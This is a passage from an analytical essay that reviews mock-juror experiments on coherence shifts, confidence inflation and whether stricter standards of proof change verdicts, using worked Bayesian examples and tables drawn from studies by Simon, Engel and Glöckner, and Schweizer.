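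Read and colleagues also found shifts in a non-legal setting. They asked 183 people to read about a dating couple and decide whether to spend $50 on a necklace as an engagement present for the woman. Buying it implied that the couple would stay together, and 37% bought it. To make some participants think harder, the researchers told them that the task measured their social intelligence, but this did not change the size of the shift. Read and colleagues report that participants were quite confident, with almost nobody in the middle of the scale. As with verdicts, though, participants could be confident in their decision without being confident that they were right about the couple.

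In most of these experiments, participants rated the evidence only after reading the whole file. In Carlson and Russo (2001), mock jurors instead rated each piece of evidence as they read it. The more they distorted the evidence, the more confident they were, although here too either could have caused the other. Their general attitudes to plaintiffs and defendants also influenced their verdicts.

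Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, improved on the earlier designs by randomising both the order of the evidence and which side each piece favoured. The 306 mock jurors still showed pronounced coherence shifts, and their leanings partway through the case affected how they judged later ambiguous evidence. They were unaware that their views had moved. Asking them to justify their decisions, or to play devil's advocate over each piece of evidence, did not reduce the effect. But Carbone found no coherence shifts among practising public defenders, so people who evaluate criminal cases may not all be equally prone to them.

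Newer work has extended the effect to feelings. *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) reported the experiments with Debbie Miller, the fictional student accused of cheating. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of emotion in three civil cases with 2,041 people in total. Participants who felt more negative towards the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence and less with the defence's, even when the evidence had nothing to do with the defendant's behaviour. In some groups a judge on video first asked participants whether they could put their biases aside, and this did not weaken the link. But Phalen and colleagues measured emotions after the verdict, so some people may have come to dislike a defendant because they had just found against him.

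### Does the side that goes first gain?

If an early leaning affects how jurors interpret everything that follows, as in Dan Kahan's simulation, the side that presents its evidence first should have an advantage. Some older mock-trial experiments support this, while others suggest the opposite. Engel and colleagues studied the question because courts differ on who speaks last. In US federal trials the prosecution does, while German law gives the defendant the last word.

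They ran two online experiments with the theft case, with 221 and 332 participants, and showed each piece of evidence only once. Some people read the incriminating evidence first, and others read a mixture throughout. The second experiment added a group who read the exculpating evidence first. Midway through, about half of the participants also had to say which verdict they were leaning towards. The table shows how those participants answered in the second experiment.

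| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt midway | Average final probability of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exculpating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The side whose evidence came last had an advantage. Hearing the incriminating evidence first made people far more likely to lean towards guilt midway through, but they ended up the least likely to convict. Kahan's simulation would predict the opposite. Asking people to state a leaning made no detectable difference to the outcome.

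Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the one-sided start. That may be right, but people could also produce the same numbers by giving more weight to whatever they read last. Among participants who read the evidence in the same order, those who leaned towards guilt midway put the final probability of guilt about 24 percentage points higher than those who leaned towards innocence. Early leanings may have had some lasting influence, or the same people may have found the defendant more suspicious throughout.

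Coherence shifts appeared in every condition and did not differ reliably between them. Ratings moved towards the chosen verdict by an average of 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second, on the 11-point scale. The order of evidence therefore helped to determine which verdict people reached, and the shift followed the verdict. (A later version of the work appeared as Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments*.)

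These shifts are fairly small. In the first of the 2001 libel experiments, the gap between the two groups grew by 1.75 points, or nearly 0.9 for each side. The shifts in the German theft case were about half to two-thirds of that size, though the comparison is rough because the questions and materials differed.

### What does an even split prove?

Carbone calls the confidence of Holyoak and Simon's students "disturbing" because about half of them reached each verdict. The reasoning is sound, since if a question has one right answer and people split evenly over it, half of them are wrong, however sure they feel. But Carbone overstates the students' confidence, writing that nearly all of them chose one of the top two ratings when 75% did.

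Suppose two jurors read the same file about a theft, and one puts the probability of guilt at 90% while the other puts it at 10%. Their errors must add up to at least 80 percentage points, whatever the warranted probability is. If it is 50%, each juror is off by 40. If it is 90%, the first is exactly right and the second is off by 80. So we can say there is a lot of confidence inflation between them without knowing who committed the theft, but we can't say which juror has it, and in an invented case no fact exists that would settle this.

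This reasoning assumes that the same probability is warranted for both jurors, but they might have started from different beliefs. In odds, 90% is 9 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9, so the jurors' final odds differ by a factor of 81. If they agree on every likelihood ratio, the evidence multiplies both jurors' odds by the same number. Their odds must then have differed by a factor of 81 before they opened the file, which is a very large difference between two people who knew nothing about the defendant.

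The jurors could also disagree about the evidence itself. If their likelihood ratios differed by a factor of about 1.44 on each of 12 independent items, those differences would multiply to a factor of roughly 81, the gap in odds between 90% and 10%. One juror might put an item's ratio at 1.2 where the other puts it at 0.83, and reasonable people can differ by that much. But all 12 disagreements would have to point the same way. If the directions were random, most of the disagreements would cancel, and the jurors' final odds would typically differ by a factor of about 3.5, which is 65% against 35%.

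In the libel experiments, students' early opinions on the six disputed points were mostly unrelated to one another, so those favoring one side should largely have offset those favoring the other. Instead, the opinions shifted to match the verdict each student reached. This shift is the best reason to think students on both sides were too confident, and a stronger one than the even split alone.

In the 1999 experiment, online speech was the only point on which the two sides already differed beforehand. Students who would later find for the company tended to agree that the law should regulate communication over the internet (average rating 1.96), while those who would find for the investor tended to disagree (average −1.09). A student who cares a great deal about that question has a legitimate reason to reach a different verdict from one who doesn't, and both may be entitled to feel confident.

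In criminal trials, jurors can also disagree because their thresholds for conviction differ. Two jurors who both put the probability of guilt at 90% can confidently reach opposite verdicts if one requires 80% and the other 98%. Opposite verdicts alone therefore don't show that jurors saw the evidence differently. In the mock trials, however, the ratings of jurors who convicted and those who acquitted shifted in opposite directions, which suggests that they did.

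People can also look overconfident because of how researchers choose cases. Someone who judges 85% of everyday disputes correctly may reasonably feel 85% sure about a new one, but she will be right less often if a researcher tests her only on disputes chosen to divide people. Holyoak and Simon designed their libel case to be ambiguous. That only partly excuses their participants' confidence, because every argument appeared beside its rival and the ambiguity was easy to see.

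A confidence rating of 3 out of 5 counts as "at least moderate", but it would be odd to read it as near certainty. In the second and third libel experiments of 2001, only 57% and 63% of students chose 4 or 5. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 means a 50% chance of having reached the best verdict, 5 means 100%, and the steps between them are equal. A 3 then means 75% and a 4 means 87.5%, so even a 4 is below the 91% threshold that follows from Blackstone's maxim. The students may well have been too confident for a case this close, but not confident enough to convict under a 95% rule.

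General-knowledge questions avoid some of these problems because researchers can mark the answers right or wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, observed that people are often overconfident about what they know. They suggested that people try to justify their chosen answer by focusing on evidence for it and disregarding evidence against it. This closely resembles a coherence shift, which makes overconfidence in mock trials more plausible. But quiz questions don't involve conflicting testimony, so the size of the error may differ in mock trials.

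Engel and colleagues used a version of the theft case in which the calculated probability of guilt was above 99.9%, but their participants' average estimates were only between about 50% and 70%, depending on the condition. By that calculation, nobody could have overestimated the probability of guilt by more than a tenth of a percentage point. People who shifted towards guilt were moving closer to the right answer, and those who thought the defendant innocent made the serious mistakes.

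The calculation depends on how far the witness's stated certainty should be believed and on whether the items are independent, so a sceptical juror could reasonably arrive at less than 99.9%. Still, the result casts doubt on using coherence shifts to measure confidence inflation. A shift shows that people moved towards their verdict, but whether they moved too far depends on where they started and what the evidence warranted.

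### Did anyone measure confidence as it rose?

Simon argues that a juror's confidence grows as they approach a verdict, so the ideal experiment would measure the same person's confidence more than once without supplying new evidence. Most of the experiments described so far used a single rating at the end. Scurich asked participants how confident they were after each piece of evidence in a rape case, but each piece was a legitimate reason to become more or less sure.

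High confidence at the end might also have other causes. Gill, Swann and Silvera (1998) proposed that people become confident when they have a rich mental picture of something, whether or not it is accurate. Anyone who spends half an hour on a detailed lawsuit will have a fairly rich picture of it. Individuals also differ in ways that an average confidence rating doesn't show. According to *How Well Do Jurors Reason?*, some people build a single story of what happened and ignore the evidence that doesn't fit, and they tend to choose more extreme verdicts and feel very certain. Others build several stories and test each against the evidence.

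In one group of their 1999 experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to rate their confidence twice, first in a preliminary leaning and then, after rating the arguments, in their final verdict. The students received no new evidence between the two ratings. Average confidence still rose from 3.36 to 3.91 on the five-point scale, an increase far too consistent across students to be due to chance. Simon and colleagues also collected both ratings in 2001 but reported only the final ones.

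The rise in confidence is real, but it is hard to interpret for several reasons. When the students first rated their confidence, they were expecting another judge's ruling that the experimenters had described as highly relevant, so the best verdict seemed to depend on something they hadn't seen. They gave the second rating after learning that the ruling wouldn't come, and they may have felt surer partly because they were no longer waiting for it.

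The analysis also left out the six students, a fifth of that group, who changed sides. If opinions had only drifted at random between the two ratings, some students would have become surer and others would have switched verdicts. With those who switched removed, the average confidence of the remaining students would still have risen.

The timing doesn't quite fit the theory either. The students' ratings of the arguments had already shifted by the time they stated a leaning and did not change significantly afterwards, but their confidence still rose. A further coherence shift probably didn't cause that rise. Confidence might lag behind the shift, or committing to a verdict might raise it separately. A rise in confidence during the main shift would support Simon's argument more directly, but the students first rated their confidence after that shift had happened.

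## Do stricter standards still change verdicts?

Even if people become too confident, a stricter standard could still protect defendants by leading jurors to acquit more often. But when a judge asks for more certainty, jurors might also, without noticing, discount the evidence of innocence more heavily until they feel certain enough to convict. If this extra distortion always offset the increase in required certainty, a stricter standard would make jurors feel surer without changing any verdicts.

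Engel takes this possibility seriously because constraint satisfaction exists to help people decide when the evidence is incomplete and conflicting. In the extreme, he writes, the mind might always decide for one side or the other. But the law expects jurors to remain unpersuaded when the evidence is inconclusive, and to rule against the side with the burden of proof, which in a criminal trial is the prosecution. They must also be able to apply a stricter or looser standard when a judge tells them to.

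### Could distortion cancel the standard?

Take the tied case from earlier, with two incriminating items that have likelihood ratios of 4 and two exculpating items with ratios of 1/4. A juror who leans slightly towards guilt might raise each incriminating ratio to the power 1.1 and each exculpating ratio to the power 0.9. The odds of guilt are then about 1.7 to 1, or 64%, which is enough under the preponderance standard. To reach 95%, the juror would need powers of about 1.53 and 0.47. If a demand for 95% certainty made the juror distort the evidence that much more, the verdict would be guilty under either standard. The stricter standard would have no effect only if jurors increased their distortion by about as much as each case required, which here is roughly fivefold.

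*Limited Diagnosticity of Criminal Trials* (Simon, 2011) makes only the weaker claim that confidence inflation undermines the higher standard. On this view, a stricter standard could still prevent some convictions, but fewer than it should. The stronger claim, that inflation fully cancels the effect of a stricter standard, is easier to test. If it is true, conviction rates should be the same under both standards, and coherence shifts should be larger under the stricter one.

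The average ratings from Simon's mock criminal trial, given earlier, first suggested cancellation. The experimenters had reminded all participants that guilt had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Participants who convicted marked down the exculpating evidence by 2.12 points, while those who acquitted marked down the incriminating evidence by only 1.00. This could mean that people who must be very sure before they convict become sure by discounting the exculpating evidence especially heavily. Engel calls this the most troubling evidence on the question.

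This evidence is weak, though. Simon told Engel that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Everyone in the experiment also had the same standard, so we can't tell from the ratings what a different standard would have done. And we might expect convicters to show the larger fall even if the standard had no influence on how people saw the evidence. Some people discount evidence more than others, and with a high threshold, those who discount the exculpating evidence most are the most likely to convict.

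### What happened when experimenters changed the standard?

A better test gives people the same case under different standards of proof. Study 2 of *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* did this with the theft case against Jason Wells. Changing the standard changed the distribution of verdicts but not the pattern of coherence shifts. Both findings count against the idea that coherence shifts fully cancel the effect of a stricter standard.

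They also raise a puzzle about how the standard works. According to Simon, more than half of the confidence ratings in these criminal-case experiments were 8 or higher on a scale from 1 to 11, and only 15% were below 6. If most people finish a case feeling confident, a rule that only requires confidence shouldn't stop many of them from convicting. Part of the answer is that these ratings include people who were confident in acquitting. But the instruction may influence what people consider a good enough case as well as how sure they have to feel.

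Engel and the psychologist Andreas Glöckner ran the fullest test, in three studies with a total of 238 people. In two of the studies, they gave two groups the same evidence but different instructions, translated from US jury instructions. They told one group to convict only if the defendant's guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, and the other to find against her if the preponderance of the evidence was against her. They collected verdicts, probabilities of guilt and confidence ratings, and measured how far ratings of the evidence had shifted.

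The stricter instruction lowered convictions. In the published version, Glöckner and Engel conclude that coherence shifts did not undermine the instructions. Engel's own report compares verdicts with probability estimates instead of giving conviction rates. With one exception, people convicted only if they put the probability of guilt above 50%. Those who convicted under the reasonable-doubt instruction mostly gave higher probabilities than those who convicted under the preponderance instruction, although a few convicted at a probability Engel calls "disturbingly low".

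This is good evidence that people can apply two different standards to the same file, but the samples are small. If the three studies were about equal in size, roughly 80 people received each instruction, and splitting them by verdict would leave about 40 in each group. Samples of this size are large enough to reveal a large difference in conviction rates, but a moderate difference in the size of coherence shifts could easily go undetected. A stricter standard might therefore reduce convictions even if it somewhat increases distortion.

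The probability estimates show that people needed to be more confident to convict under the stricter standard, but not how strong the evidence had to be to make them that confident. People gave the estimates after reading the whole case, when their view of the evidence had probably already shifted. A participant who required 90% before convicting may have reached 90% by discounting the exculpatory evidence.

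Older experiments also suggest that instructions matter. In one by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, described by Temple Law School, fewer mock jurors convicted when the reasonable-doubt instruction required them to be "sure and certain" of guilt than when it said they need not be absolutely sure. In 1979, Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman found that mock jurors were more likely to acquit if they heard about reasonable doubt before the evidence instead of at the end. The timing shouldn't matter much if jurors apply the standard only after weighing the evidence. Jurors who heard it early may have judged the prosecution's evidence more critically, or those who heard it late may have already settled on a verdict. Either way, an early instruction seems to make jurors more cautious, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the cancellation hypothesis.

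### Acquitting for want of evidence

As in Simon's data, Engel and Glöckner found larger overall coherence shifts among people who convicted than among those who acquitted. Engel offers a more reassuring explanation. People discounted the incriminating evidence less under the reasonable-doubt instruction than under the preponderance instruction. He argues that many of them acquitted "for want of evidence", so they could find the case unproved without persuading themselves that the prosecution's witnesses were wrong.

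Suppose a juror in a theft trial believes an eyewitness who saw the defendant near the safe, but also finds the defendant's alibi fairly convincing. Under the preponderance standard, she has to decide which of the two is more credible, and she may then come to doubt the other. Under the criminal standard, she can acquit because she can't explain the alibi away, and she may still think the eyewitness was probably right.

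Simon's averages fit this account quite well. People who acquitted ended up rating the incriminating evidence at 0.02, almost exactly neutral, whereas those who convicted ended up rejecting the evidence of innocence. People have to overcome that evidence to convict, but they only have to be left in doubt to acquit.

The statistical support for Engel's explanation is weaker. In his regression, the effect of the standard of proof on how people re-rated conflicting evidence has a p-value of 0.09, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. He also says this result applies to people who convicted, but his explanation is mainly about people who acquitted. That may be a slip, but as reported, the regression does not clearly test the explanation.

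Engel connects the finding to the story model, a theory by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. It holds that jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened. They judge the story by how much of the evidence it covers, whether it is consistent, plausible and complete, and whether another story would explain the evidence equally well. Engel suggests that jurors demand more on each of these criteria under a stricter standard, so a small fact that doesn't fit the prosecution's story may be enough for an acquittal.

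In a constraint satisfaction network, a stricter standard could require a larger gap between the activations of the two verdicts. The network settles the same way under any standard, which is applied only afterward. In the simulation about rampant cheating, "cheated" settled at an activation of 0.80 and "did not cheat" at 0.31, a gap of 0.49. If a lenient rule required a gap of 0.2 and a strict one required 0.8, a reader with these activations would find the student guilty only under the lenient rule. Engel thinks a full account would also need a minimum level of overall consistency, since jurors seem to care about unexplained evidence as well as which verdict has more support.

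Engel suggests that a few sentences from a judge raise the required gap by making jurors feel personally responsible, which attaches a sense of danger to convicting. He borrows the idea from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who calls such emotional signals somatic markers. The evidence comes from a gambling experiment in which most people learned to avoid options that combined large gains with ruinous losses. People with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions kept choosing those options and quickly went bankrupt. Unlike the gamblers, who saw their losses, jurors rarely learn that they convicted an innocent person. Engel's suggestion is plausible, but it goes well beyond what his own experiments measured.

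Requiring a larger gap between the verdicts would prevent some convictions, but coherence shifts would still widen the gap. In the earlier example with an identification and an alibi, the two verdicts started almost level and finished at 0.9 and −0.8, a gap of 1.7, which would satisfy even the strict rule. People who acquit for lack of evidence may see the case more accurately than those who feel they must reject one side's witnesses. But Simon's argument concerns the people who convict, and the acquitters' restraint doesn't show that those people weighed the evidence properly.

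### Changing the strength of the evidence

If a standard of proof works as intended, verdicts should depend on the strength of the evidence as well as on the instruction. Glöckner and Engel tested this by changing the probabilities stated in the case while keeping the other facts the same. Even "massive changes" in these numbers affected neither conviction rates nor participants' probability estimates. In the earlier working-paper version, they made the slightly weaker claim that substantial changes in the probability of guilt had very little effect on convictions.

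Glöckner and Engel compare a witness who is 80% sure of what she saw with one who is 99% sure. If the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced and we can take the witness's certainty at face value, the odds of guilt are 4 to 1 with the first witness and 99 to 1 with the second, almost 25 times higher. A juror with a 95% threshold should acquit in the first case and convict in the second, but a juror who registers only that "a witness was fairly sure" will treat the two cases alike.

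It is sensible for jurors to be somewhat insensitive to how sure a witness says she is. As Simon points out, witnesses are often more or less certain than their accuracy justifies, and jurors tend to trust their certainty too much. A careful juror shouldn't treat a witness who says she is 99% sure as if she were right 99 times in 100. But a surer witness usually deserves at least a little more weight, so completely ignoring large changes in how sure she says she is would be hard to defend.

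Forensic evidence raises the same problem. According to the US National Association of Science Writers, mock jurors in research by the psychologist Kristy Martire found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000 before the forensic evidence, the first ratio would raise the probability of guilt to about 31% and the second to 99.8%. When an expert described evidence against the defendant as "weak or limited", over half the participants thought him less likely to be guilty than before, although such evidence should make guilt slightly more likely.

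Glöckner and Engel think people struggle with such numbers because they have nothing to compare them with. A juror who hears that a witness is 80% sure may not know whether that is high or low for a witness, so they recommend giving jurors context for the numbers. They also think intuition contributes, because people who build an overall picture of a case may take in that there was a witness but not how reliable she was.

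The working paper also reports that changing the probabilities affected the size of people's coherence shifts. This could reflect a different kind of cancellation, in which people adjust their view of the evidence until it supports much the same verdict whatever the probabilities were. A simpler explanation is that changing the probabilities may change people's initial ratings, and therefore how much room they have to shift later. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the success of the instructions as proof that coherence shifts are harmless.

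### Words and numbers in the instructions

Verbal instructions have not worked in every experiment. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton reported in 1985 that legal definitions of the standards of proof did not have the intended effect on mock jurors' verdicts, but definitions that expressed each standard as a probability did. Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, covers studies of all three US standards. In those studies, verdicts for the plaintiff became rarer as the standard became stricter only when the definition included a number, with or without the usual legal wording.

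Glöckner and Engel cite Kagehiro's work as initial evidence that people might offset a stricter standard by distorting the evidence more. But this is a poor explanation for why the verbal definitions failed, because the numerical ones worked. If jurors can inflate their confidence until they feel "firmly convinced", they should also be able to inflate it until they feel 95% sure. More likely, they didn't understand how the verbal standards differed. Kagehiro's review supports this explanation, since it credits numbers with communicating levels of certainty more precisely and concisely.

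Verbal instructions may have worked for Glöckner and Engel because they compared only the two ends of the range. Kagehiro's review also covers "clear and convincing evidence", which jurors could easily confuse with the standard above or below it. The verdicts for plaintiffs show that the review dealt with civil disputes, whereas a criminal trial may remind people that they should be reluctant to convict. The exact wording probably matters too, as Kerr and colleagues found, and courts are still arguing about it. In 2022, Colorado added a reference to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty, and according to *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, critics fear that this lowers the prosecution's burden.

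People can respond to numbers in an instruction even though they ignore them in the evidence, because a number in an instruction doesn't require any calculation. A juror who hears "95%" can take it to mean "be very careful" and will probably convict less often than one who hears "51%". To respond correctly to a witness's 80%, the juror has to combine it with everything else in the case. So when numerical standards change verdicts, this shows that jurors grasp which standard is stricter, but not that they work out the probability of guilt and compare it with the standard.

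### How much proof do jurors end up requiring?

A stricter instruction can reduce convictions and still let jurors convict on too little proof. Imagine 500 defendants, 100 at each of five warranted probabilities of guilt: 40%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 97%. Suppose jurors exaggerate all the evidence equally, as in the earlier example where they squared the odds. Under the preponderance standard, they convict the 400 defendants above 50%, as they should. Under a 95% threshold, they should convict only the 100 defendants at 97%, but they convict 200, because a case that warrants 85% feels to them like 97%.

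An experimenter who compared these jurors under the two standards would see convictions fall from 400 to 200, and could rightly say that the stricter standard had worked. Yet the jurors would still have convicted twice as many people as that standard allows. On average, 18 of the 200 would be innocent, compared with 3 of the 100 whom the jurors should have convicted. Glöckner and Engel's results show that a stricter standard has some effect on verdicts, but that effect may still be too small.

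We also can't judge the level from a conviction rate alone. Cicchini (2016) gave 300 mock jurors a summary of a criminal case, with testimony from three witnesses, and randomly assigned them to different instructions. Of those told only to search for the truth, 29.6% convicted. That is a low rate for people who had not been told to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, and presumably many of them found the prosecution's case weak. The same instruction might have led to a far higher rate with stronger evidence.

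When Glöckner and Engel asked people for the lowest probability of guilt that would justify a conviction, the answers under the two instructions differed less clearly than the verdicts did. Engel also cites earlier research in which people's estimates of what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means ranged from 51% to 91%, and a later study in which they ranged from 30% to 100%. People may know that one instruction calls for more caution than another without having a specific probability in mind.

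To find out how much proof jurors require, an experimenter would have to vary the warranted probability of guilt and see where people start to convict. Glöckner and Engel varied it, but their participants hardly responded to the changes. Such data may not contain a threshold, at least not one that corresponds to the calculated probability of guilt.

If one accepts the calculated probabilities, their participants also required too much proof under both standards, convicting less often than they should have. Defendants could still be convicted on too little evidence, because a conviction rate that doesn't follow the evidence can be too low in strong cases and too high in weak ones. Suppose 40% of jurors convict whether the warranted probability is 70% or 99%. With a 95% threshold, none should convict in the first case and all should in the second. If a stricter instruction lowered both rates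 to 25%, it would prevent some unjustified convictions in the weak case but cause more mistaken acquittals in the strong one.

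## Do people convict below the threshold they state?

Researchers can check whether people apply a threshold by asking those who have just convicted someone how probable they think guilt is and how probable it must be to convict. A juror who answers 80% and 95% has convicted below her own threshold, whether or not she weighed the evidence properly.

The legal scholar Mark Schweizer asked students both questions in an experiment published in 2014. He also asked them about each item of evidence separately. This let him compare their holistic assessment, in which they judged the evidence as a whole, with the probability of guilt implied by their item-by-item answers.

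### One theft, assessed in two ways

The 98 students were at the University of Erfurt and mostly studied education or psychology. They read a version of the theft case in which the defendant is called Hans. €5,200 went missing from a safe that eight people had access to. The next day, Hans paid off a bank loan of €4,870. He says his sister-in-law, who owns a flower shop, gave him the money, but he has no receipt and doesn't call her as a witness. He had a grievance against the company, which had recently refused him a promotion, and he had a criminal record from when he was 18.

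Each student gave a verdict and then a holistic estimate of the probability of guilt. Next they said what probability they thought a criminal conviction required. They then read the definition of the criminal standard that Germany's Federal Supreme Court uses, and said what probability they thought it required. After that, they estimated how probable guilt was before the main evidence, and how likely each item of evidence was under each of two assumptions. For example, they estimated how likely the technician was to say he saw Hans leaving the office if Hans had left it, and how likely if Hans hadn't. Each pair of estimates gives a likelihood ratio.

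A computer combined the answers using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each fact to the things it makes more or less likely. It applied Bayes' rule along all the arrows at once. Among students who convicted, the average answers to the two questions about the technician's testimony were 89.3% and 23.6%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. But the testimony bears directly only on whether Hans left the office, so its effect on the odds of guilt also depends on how strongly leaving points to guilt. These students thought there was a 74.7% chance that he would have left at that time if he took the money, and 41.8% if he didn't. Even certain proof that he left would therefore multiply the odds of guilt by only about 1.8, and the testimony by itself multiplies them by about 1.4.

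The table gives the average probability of guilt at each stage.

| Probability of guilt | Students who convicted (61) | Students who acquitted (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main evidence | 24.2% | 20.6% |
| Holistic, after reading the case | 80.4% | 45.0% |
| Holistic, after the questions on each item | 75.7% | 45.1% |
| Computed from the student's own answers | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Computed, ignoring the missing witness | 50.5% | 40.5% |

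The students who convicted and those who acquitted started with nearly the same estimates and ended 35 percentage points apart. Their answers about the separate items can't account for a gap that large, because when the network combined those answers, the gap was only 6 points. After answering the questions, the students who acquitted didn't change their own estimates at all, and those who convicted lowered theirs by less than 5 points.

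When asked about single items of evidence, the students who convicted rated the testimony of the woman who gave Hans his alibi as slightly more informative than the other students did, with a likelihood ratio of 4.9 against 3.2. A coherence shift should have made them play her testimony down, and any shift should have been complete, because they had already given their verdicts. They did take his presence at the school as slightly weaker evidence that he hadn't driven away from the office just after the theft, which partly offsets their higher rating of her testimony. They also gave the incriminating items somewhat more force, but the differences were small, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Coherence shifts may therefore change what people believe about a case more than they change likelihood ratios. The agreement ratings in the earlier experiments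 couldn't separate the two.

Across all 98 students, the average estimate of guilt was 67.0% when made holistically and 66.7% when computed. Computation lowered the estimates of students who convicted but raised the estimates of those who acquitted by more, so it is not a cure for overconfidence in guilt.

### How far can the computed figures be trusted?

Some of the convergence is probably noise. The standard deviation of the computed probabilities was about 36 points in each group, compared with 21 and 27 for the holistic estimates, because many students answered 0% or 100% to questions about single items. Near those extremes, a small change in an answer has a large effect. Answering 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, changes a likelihood ratio tenfold. If the computed figures had been random, the two groups would have had the same average, and the method would have seemed to work perfectly.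 With spreads this wide, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The real gap is very likely smaller than 35 points, but it could be 15 or 20.

Schweizer had expected the computation to reduce disagreement between individuals, as it did in Schum and Martin's 1982 study, but disagreement increased. Schum and Martin's 20 participants each made 800 probability judgements over several days, while the Erfurt students had an hour and most had presumably never done anything like it.

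Another 16 students, about one in seven of those who finished the questionnaire, gave answers that made the evidence impossible. One said there was no chance that Hans was at the school event and no chance that the witness would say he was there if he wasn't, yet the witness did say so. These students' answers didn't produce a usable figure, so Schweizer had to exclude them. Their holistic estimates were at least as polarised as everyone else's (80.2% for the 11 who convicted and 23.1% for the five who acquitted), so leaving them out didn't exaggerate the original gap.

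The missing witness makes a larger difference. Students who convicted put the chance that Hans wouldn't call his sister-in-law at 9.4% if she had given him the money, and 65% if she hadn't. Her absence multiplies the odds against his story by almost 7 and adds about 20 percentage points to the average computed probability of guilt. Schweizer argues that a court shouldn't draw this inference, because the prosecution could have called her too. It would have been fairer to ask the students how likely it was that neither side would call her. Without the inference, the average probability for students who convicted is barely above 50%.

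Schweizer also designed a single network and used it for every student. When he tried a less accurate arrangement of the alibi evidence, the averages became 67.9% and 59.7%, so that choice made little difference, but the students might have drawn very different diagrams. For their version of the theft case, Engel and colleagues calculated a probability of guilt above 99.9%. The students' own numbers produce much lower probabilities, which is a reason not to treat either result as the warranted probability.

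### Counting the convictions

The comparison with the students' thresholds doesn't require a network. On average, the students thought a conviction required a 94% probability of guilt. After reading the Supreme Court's definition, they put the legal requirement at only 74%, although German legal writers usually put it well above 90%. The definition may have sounded lenient because it emphasizes that a judge doesn't need absolute certainty and may draw inferences that are possible but not compelling.

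In each cell of the table below, the first number is how many of the 61 students who convicted gave an estimate that met the threshold. The second is the same count for the 37 who acquitted.

| Threshold | Holistic estimate | Computed | Computed, ignoring the missing witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 11 and 0 | 19 and 8 | 10 and 1 |
| The student's reading of the legal standard | 38 and 4 | 36 and 16 | 19 and 7 |
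| Average of all students' own thresholds (94%) | 19 and 2 | 30 and 14 | 11 and 3 |
| Average reading of the legal standard (74%) | 46 and 6 | 39 and 19 | 20 and 5 |

Fifty of the 61 students who convicted Hans did so below the threshold they stated a moment later, and 23 convicted below even their own reading of the legal standard. They could easily have made their answers consistent by naming a lower threshold, but most didn't.

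Part of this arises because 42 of the 98 students set their threshold for conviction at 100%, which nobody could meet. The published averages with and without these students imply that about 27 of them convicted. Even excluding those 27, at least 23 of the other 34 students who convicted fell short of their own thresholds, which were all below 100%.

The bottom two rows suggest what threshold the students actually used. Of the 31 who put the probability of guilt between 74% and 94%, 27 convicted. Of the 46 who put it below 74%, 15 convicted. These 42 convictions are inconsistent with a rule of convicting only at 94% or above.

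In the computed column, 19 of the students who convicted cleared their own threshold, up from 11 with the holistic estimates. If item-by-item assessment removes confidence inflation, that number should have fallen. It rose because the computed probabilities were widely spread, so more students were close to 100% even though the average fell. Eight students who had acquitted also cleared their own threshold, so by their own figures they should have convicted. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to protect defendants. Ignoring the missing witness lowers the counts to 10 students who convicted and 1 who acquitted, close to the counts from the holistic estimates.

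With the lenient 74% threshold and the missing witness included, the computed figures would justify 58 convictions, close to the actual 61. But 19 of those 58 would come from students who had acquitted.

### Estimating a threshold from verdicts

Asking people for their threshold assumes that they know it. The alternative is to estimate an implied threshold from what they do. Researchers collect a probability of guilt and a verdict from each person and fit a curve, called a logistic regression, which describes how the chance of convicting rises with the stated probability:

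ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × s.

Here s is a person's estimate of the probability of guilt, p is the chance that someone with that estimate will convict, and a and b are the values that best fit the data. When people are as likely to convict as to acquit, p is one half and the left side is zero, so the implied threshold is s = −a/b.

The threshold implied by people's verdicts can be far below the one they state. In *The civil standard of proof*, Schweizer (2013) gave 160 Swiss judges and judicial clerks a dispute over a loan of 20,000 francs with no written contract. Swiss law requires full conviction in civil cases as well as criminal ones, a standard legal writers put at 90% or more. Asked directly, the judges and clerks gave a median threshold of 91%. To estimate the implied threshold, Schweizer pooled their verdicts with those of 227 members of the German public who had read the same dispute.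 The estimate was 63% (95% confidence interval 59% to 67%), and the regression found no significant difference between the court members and the public.

The fitted numbers for the public were about −5.0 for a and 0.081 for b, which gives an implied threshold of 5.0 / 0.081, or about 62%. According to the same curve, someone who thinks the lender's story is 80% likely will order repayment about 81% of the time, and someone who thinks it 50% likely will do so about 28% of the time. The chance of ordering repayment therefore rises gradually instead of jumping at 62%. An implied threshold also describes a group and may not match the threshold of anyone in it. If half the members switched at 50% and the other half at 90%, the curve would put the threshold at about 70%.

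Schweizer tried a third method, based on how serious people consider each kind of mistake. A group of 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officers imagined having 100,000 francs to spend on preventing the possible outcomes of a loan case. Most spent half on preventing wrongful orders to pay and half on preventing wrongful refusals. Because the group gave the two mistakes nearly equal weight, its threshold came out at 51%. The three methods therefore put the same profession's threshold at 91%, 63% and 51%.

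The implied threshold also depended on who sued. It rose to 86% when the borrower sued instead, asking the court to declare that he owed nothing. Few participants granted that request, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the study doesn't convincingly explain the difference.

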